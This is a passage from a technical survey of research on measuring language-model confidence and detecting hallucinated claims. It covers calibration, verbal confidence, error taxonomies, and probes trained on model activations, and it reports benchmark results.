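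This leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training with rewards or preferences may break calibration, because it doesn't minimise the same loss. Step-by-step reasoning may also break it, because a model often can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

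A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that differences in calibration come from the type of training. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained to imitate example answers, using the same loss as pretraining. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made calibration much worse.

Base models were underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned before answering. On school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many sampled answers differed from it. The researchers also trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's final answers would be distributed. Models whose add-ons predicted this more accurately were better calibrated.

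Good calibration over meanings, like any good calibration, doesn't guarantee good error detection. The tests also used questions with a single answer. The theorem allows any grouping of texts, so one could group biographies of Berg by the graduation year they give, but a model may be unable to predict that year before it starts writing, and nobody has tested whether it can.

Calibration over a whole response is also not enough to flag false claims in a long answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models and found that those that seemed well calibrated over whole responses were poorly calibrated on individual claims. An average confidence of 0.8 matches the accuracy of an answer with eight true claims and two false ones, even if the false claims have the highest confidence.

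### Asking the model about its own claims

Another approach is to show the model its own claim and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with a prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The confidence score is the probability of the first option, which they call P(True). As with multiple-choice questions, the reply is a single letter, so the score doesn't include uncertainty about which topic or wording to choose.

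P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included 20 solved examples, but without examples it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped a lot on short answers but less on programs and worked math solutions. Smaller models' answers were easier to judge for models of every size. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers are harder because they lie close to the limit of what it can tell apart.

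Many later studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is called verbal confidence, and it needs no access to token probabilities. Small models do this badly on long answers. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared several scores for each sentence in answers by Llama-3-8B. The table gives the rank correlation between score and accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. LUQ is the method from the previous section that compares full answers.

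| Score | Topics from chatbot conversations | Biographies | PopQA subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| LUQ | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Verbal confidence after reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The last row shows what training can add. The researchers trained the model to put a confidence score after each sentence. If a fact-checking model gives a sentence an accuracy of $f$ and the stated confidence is $c$, the reward rises with

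$$f\log c + (1-f)\log(1-c).$$

The expected score is highest at $c = f$, so exaggerating confidence lowers it. For a sentence with an accuracy of 0.6, a stated confidence of 0.6 gives an expected score of −0.67, and 0.9 gives −0.98.

The trained model ranked sentences about as well as LUQ, but its calibration error was 2.5–6.2%, compared with 21.5–29.5% for LUQ. It was also about 20 times faster in a test with Gemma 2, because it doesn't have to generate extra answers. All the training topics came from chatbot conversations, so the biographies and PopQA subjects test how well the model handles new material.

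The model may have the information despite the poor results before training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token entropy in Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong answers much better than the model's stated confidence did, and argues that the model has a usable signal but doesn't express it in its stated confidence.

Confidence tracks truth better in larger models. Bouchard and colleagues tested claims from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verbal confidence was more accurate than the method that asks a question about each claim, but less accurate than comparing full answers.

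The highest figures for verbal confidence come from a very small study. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three extra answers. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

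The researchers then had DeepSeek state five facts about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each fact. The AUROC was 0.88, but only five of the 100 claims were clearly false, so each of them determined a fifth of the figure. DeepSeek gave one of the five a confidence of at least 0.9. An automatic judge had marked 20 claims as false, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts by hand.

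Verbal confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the trivia answers fixed and reworded the request, for instance by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4–9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A threshold set with one prompt may therefore not work with another.

### Which errors each score can detect

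A score can only detect errors that affect what it measures. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether the model repeats the wrong answer in other samples and whether it gives that answer with high token confidence. The taxonomy is named after the four combinations. The last column of the table lists the scores that should detect each type of error. A judge is a second language model that assesses the answer.

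| Type of error | Same answer in every sample? | High token confidence? | Scores that should detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | Yes | Agreement, judge |
| Entrenched | Yes | Yes | Judge with independent training |
| Confabulation | No | No | Agreement, token scores, judge |
| Knotted | Yes | No | Token scores, judge |

"Confabulation" is narrower here than in the work on semantic entropy, where the term covers any arbitrary error and so would include Drift.

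Drift can occur because a token score need not equal the probability of the answer. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.9 should repeat it in about nine of ten samples, but a score averaged over many tokens can stay high even when the one token that changes from sample to sample has a low probability. The Knotted type can arise when a model always gives the same wrong answer but can phrase it in so many ways that each phrasing has a low probability.

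Drift should be much more common in long answers. The model was nearly certain of "Copenhagen" once it had named the Danish academy, but if it wrote Berg's biography again, it might name a different academy in a different city. Token scores would miss this error, but comparing full answers could find it, which may be one reason the comparison beats token scores by such a wide margin on biographies.

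Chauhan tested the taxonomy on 500 short questions from each of four datasets, using answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is an independent test because it isn't used to define the four types. For Llama on PopQA, 72% of the errors on which the judge and the agreement score disagreed were ones the model repeated across samples, which is where agreement should fail.

Another test was whether the kind of question predicts the type. Answers about rare subjects were expected to be mostly Confabulation, which was the largest group for all three models, at 38–50% of answers. Answers about popular subjects were expected to be Entrenched, and 53–87% were. The second result is weak evidence because there were only 45 such questions and the percentages appear to include correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and confident.

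The scores failed most clearly on questions that have no answer. The models invented answers 88–93% of the time, and 62–72% of all responses to these questions were of the Entrenched type. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.68 on trivia to 0.33, so it tended to score invented answers as more reliable than appropriate refusals. No weighted combination of the scores did much better than chance. Chauhan recommends detecting such questions before the model answers and either refusing them or looking for outside sources.

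For long answers, Chauhan proposes assigning a type to each claim but does not test this. Software would have to find the same claim in differently worded answers and decide which tokens express it. Both steps can introduce errors, and a true detail that other answers leave out would look inconsistent.

### When training on past mistakes helps

Developers can also use a model's record of right and wrong answers to train it to predict, before answering, whether it will get a question right. Kadavath and colleagues did this with a 52-billion-parameter model and found that the ability transferred poorly to some new tasks. After training on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on completing the last word of a story. Adding other tasks, including story completion, to the training data raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85.

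In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined what such training teaches. They tested ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They define its consistency as $1 - H/\log M$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. This is the same formula as first-token confidence, but limited to the listed options.

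A model's consistency and accuracy can differ sharply. If it gives a probability of 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the training questions had not covered. Part of the gain may come from a change in method, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number while the trained ones used an added output layer.

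On the medical questions, however, one Qwen model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation (0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic topics were similar to one another, whereas a medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

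The models could use their consistency as a signal for any question, and they learned to do so early in training. They took longer to learn how accurate they were, which seems to have required experience with similar questions. A false statement that a model has learned firmly can produce the same internal signal as a true one, so the researchers doubt that a model can always detect its consistent errors from its internal signals.

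The study covers only multiple-choice questions, but it suggests a possible limit on trained confidence in long answers. Outside its training topics, the model trained by Zhang and colleagues might mostly be estimating, with little compute, how consistent its answers would be. That would explain why it ranks sentences about as well as LUQ. But the two scores can't be measuring exactly the same thing, because combining them raised the rank correlation by about 0.05.

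## Do the model's internal activations hold a better signal?

Training a model to state its confidence can bring out information that its token probabilities leave out. A detector can also take that information directly from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next-token distribution. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe uses these hidden states to predict some property, such as whether a name is false. The simplest kind is linear:

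$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b).$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the model's output does not change.

### Why activations might contain more

The next-token distribution only has to predict what comes next, and it can do that well without reflecting whether the text is true. In the invented biography of Anna Berg, "Copenhagen" had a probability of 0.98 once the model had named the Danish academy. The hidden states may still encode that the model has learned nothing about Berg, and a probe can use that information even if it doesn't affect the next word.

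*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found such a signal using sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into simpler components. Some of these components indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Manipulating them could make the model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

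A probe also has an advantage in timing, because it reads a hidden state $h_i$ that the model computes after choosing the token. That state can reflect how well the chosen token fits the rest of the text, whereas token entropy is the same whichever token the model picks.

### Training a detector on long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on the kind of long answers where token scores had done badly in the same study. They wrote a new set of prompts, about ten times as large as LongFact, covering specialised topics, biographies, citations and court cases. Each of their two main models answered 8,000 prompts that called for long answers and one or two thousand trivia questions. Claude searched the web to label the entities in the long answers, and every token in an entity took that entity's label. With answers from three more models, the training set came to about 25,000 examples.

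These labels are too broad for single tokens. If the model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the words "born in" still carry the label "false". The researchers therefore combined two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big).$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for a false item and $-\log(1-p)$ for a true one. The first sum runs over all tokens, and the weight $w_i$ is ten times as large for tokens inside entities. The second sum runs over entities and uses only the highest token score in each.

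Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the phrase is false, the average loss per token is 1.58, mostly because of the low scores on harmless words. The loss on the highest score is only 0.11, since one high score is enough to flag the phrase. If the phrase is true, the loss on the highest score is 2.30, so the probe has to keep every token's score low. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe moves from learning from every token to concentrating on the most informative one.

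The researchers also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model that adjust its hidden states for the task. The table gives the AUROC for both versions. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the score for a whole solution is its highest token score.

| Test set | Linear, 8B | Linear, 70B | With adapters, 8B | With adapters, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
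| LongFact | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On trivia, the smaller model's linear probe did slightly worse than token entropy (0.94). On LongFact, where the token scores had failed, the probe beat them all by at least 0.09.

With adapters, the larger model's detector found 72% of the false entities in LongFact answers at a 10% false positive rate. In the earlier example, where 18 of an answer's 120 entities were false, it would flag 13 false entities and 10 true ones. About 5% of the unflagged entities would still be false, compared with 12% when using token entropy.

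Adapters change the model that writes the text, which can make its answers worse. With no constraint on that change, the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71% to 63%, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original next-token distribution removed both losses and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

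Obeso and colleagues also used the detector to stop answers while the model was writing them. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the 70B model normally attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. When they stopped each answer as soon as the detector scored any token above 0.5, the model attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% of all questions, but correct ones also fell, from 21% to 10%. They consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

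*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Google's Gemma 3 12B, with one probe to locate entities and another to judge them. The second probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the entities. In live use, where the first probe had to find the entities, the system caught 56% of the false ones, and 85% of its flags were correct. The live figures come from a single threshold that the researchers did not tune, so they don't show how much the ranking got worse.

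### Short answers are not enough for training

Labels for trivia questions cost far less than labels for long answers, so training probes on trivia alone would be convenient. Obeso and colleagues tested whether this works, using linear probes on the smaller Llama model. Probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind those trained on long answers when tested on long answers, and more trivia data didn't close the gap. On trivia questions, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained ones.

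One likely reason is that the trivia set contains only questions the model always got right or always got wrong. A probe can separate those by detecting whether the model has learned anything about the subject. But in a biography, the model may have learned a lot about the person and still get one date wrong. The long answers probably also include many easy cases, which would explain why training on them carries over to trivia.

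### The writer's doubt or a reader's judgement

Obeso and colleagues conclude that probes mostly capture signs of falsehood that models share. They trained a detector on each of five models and tested it on answers that the other four had written. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. This is evidence against a narrow version of the idea that probes detect uncertainty that was present while the model was writing but wasn't expressed.

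In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on models' activations to find the token where a false passage begins. Classifiers trained on an outside model's activations matched or beat those trained on the activations of the model that wrote the text, including when the outside model was smaller. The models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and one of the three test sets contained just 57 tokens where a false passage began.

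*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used the activations of a separate observer model instead of those of the model that wrote the answer. The observer processed the source documents, question and finished answer from RAGTruth, and a linear probe used the average of its hidden states over the answer. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on answers by six different models. Prompting the same observers to say whether any part of the answer lacked support gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73. The result shows that activations can carry a reader's judgement, but because the observers could check the answers against the documents, it is little evidence about facts that an observer would have to know already.

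The two interpretations are closer than they seem. A model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so they are the same whether the model or someone else wrote the text. The model that wrote a text and another model reading it therefore differ in what they have learned, and models trained on similar text are likely to lack many of the same facts. If an obscure scientist is unfamiliar to both models, the reader's unfamiliarity is good evidence that the writer was guessing.

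The effect of model size fits this explanation. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, detectors built on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the answers, and all detectors did worse on answers from larger models. The researchers suggest that a larger model's answers may include correct facts that were never learned by the smaller model the detector is built on, so the detector can't distinguish them from fabrications. Larger models also had more adapter weights, which may partly explain why their detectors did better.

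Cross-model transfer also helps people who can't see a commercial model's activations. They can run its answers through an open model and probe that one, though this takes extra computation.

### A detector that processes only text

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains the outside reader itself specifically to detect hallucinations, whereas a linear probe leaves the model it uses unchanged. The detector, TokenHD, is a separate Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It scores every token of the answer from the text of the question and answer, without access to the writer's activations.

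The training labels came from four other models, which marked the errors in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 and o3 marked the test set. On four mathematics benchmarks, the largest detector had an F1 score of 0.64 to 0.69 for the tokens in wrong solutions, and it left 96 to 99% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged. The smallest version scored 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model that checked the solutions in writing.

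The detector was weaker on material unlike its training data, and adding similar material to the training data didn't always help much. On computer code by GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score was 0.41 to 0.49, and it rose to 0.70 to 0.74 after the researchers added code to the training data. On mathematical solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the score rose only from 0.41 to 0.42 after they added that model's solutions.

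A reader can check a step in a calculation from the text alone, but only someone who knows Anna Berg's graduation year can check it. TokenHD's results therefore don't show how well a text-only detector would work on biographies.

### Probes that predict disagreement

Probes can be trained without labels for truth. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained theirs to predict semantic entropy instead. They computed the entropy once from sampled answers to a set of training questions, divided the questions into high and low entropy, and fitted a linear probe to the hidden states from a single answer to each question. The trained probe estimates in one pass how much the sampled answers would disagree. It also works on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

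One experiment tested whether these probes respond to the model's uncertainty or only to the type of question. The researchers paired each trivia question with a passage containing its answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had never been trained on questions with passages.

On familiar kinds of questions, semantic entropy probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new kinds of questions, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC than the correctness probes, by 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers and by 0.02 to 0.06 for "long" answers, which were single sentences of about 100 characters. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in the model's activations than truth because uncertainty is a property of the model, while truth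 depends on the world. The probes performed worse than semantic entropy computed from sampled answers, and they should also miss errors that the model repeats every time.

A later comparison, *PARALLAX* (2026), is much less favourable. It tried to remove benchmark flaws that let detectors succeed without detecting false statements. Semantic entropy probes and most other detectors that use activations then did little better than chance. Two methods still performed well, including SAPLMA, an older classifier trained directly on true and false statements. Both averaged an AUROC of about 0.88 across twelve models on one benchmark.

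### False relations between real things

If detectors mostly measure familiarity, they should miss errors about familiar subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* with short prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama has strong links with Chicago, so a model may answer "Chicago" through much the same process it uses to recall correct facts about him. For a person the model doesn't know, it has no such link and produces an arbitrary city.

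To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token distribution changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers, using Llama 3 8B's answers.

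| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For unassociated errors, page views alone did almost as well as the probes, which suggests that familiarity explains much of the probes' success. Probes ranked associated errors better than chance, but answer probability did not. This contrast comes partly from how the researchers defined the categories, because they sorted errors by how strongly the answer depends on the subject, and that dependence also shapes the hidden states. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors but were concentrated among the most popular subjects.

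A long answer can state many false relations between real entities. Obeso and colleagues say that this kind of error has no single false entity for a detector to find. In such cases, their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

### Transfer to new subjects

A linear probe separates true from false claims along one direction in the space of hidden states, and that direction may depend on the training data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that the directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.12. As a simplified example, suppose false claims lie two standard deviations from true ones along the best direction for one dataset, with the same noise in every direction. A probe using that direction would have an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92. A probe using a direction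 at a cosine of 0.12 to it would keep 12% of the separation, and its AUROC would be 0.57.

Training probes on broader data can help them generalize. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth or honesty test they were trained on, but some did badly on other kinds, with one scoring 0.28. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. This suggests that directions that work across kinds of test exist, but training on narrow data may not find them.

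The long-answer detectors were trained on varied material, which may be why they performed no worse on HealthBench. HealthBench is a mild test of transfer, because their training prompts already included medical topics. The result on mathematics is stronger evidence that they learned something general.

Results on realistic text are sometimes worse. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested SAPLMA on factual sentences that language models had generated. For OPT-6.7b, an older open model, SAPLMA scored between 0.46 and 0.52 depending on the layer, about the same as guessing (0.5). This result is hard to reconcile with SAPLMA's success in *PARALLAX*, although the test used only 421 sentences from this model on five topics.

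Errors also become harder to flag reliably as models make fewer of them. Rathmayr and colleagues report that their probes had an F1 score of 0.74 to 0.76 on answers from all six models they tested. About a third of those answers contained unsupported text. For the two models where that rate was near 10%, the F1 score fell to about 0.40 at the same threshold.
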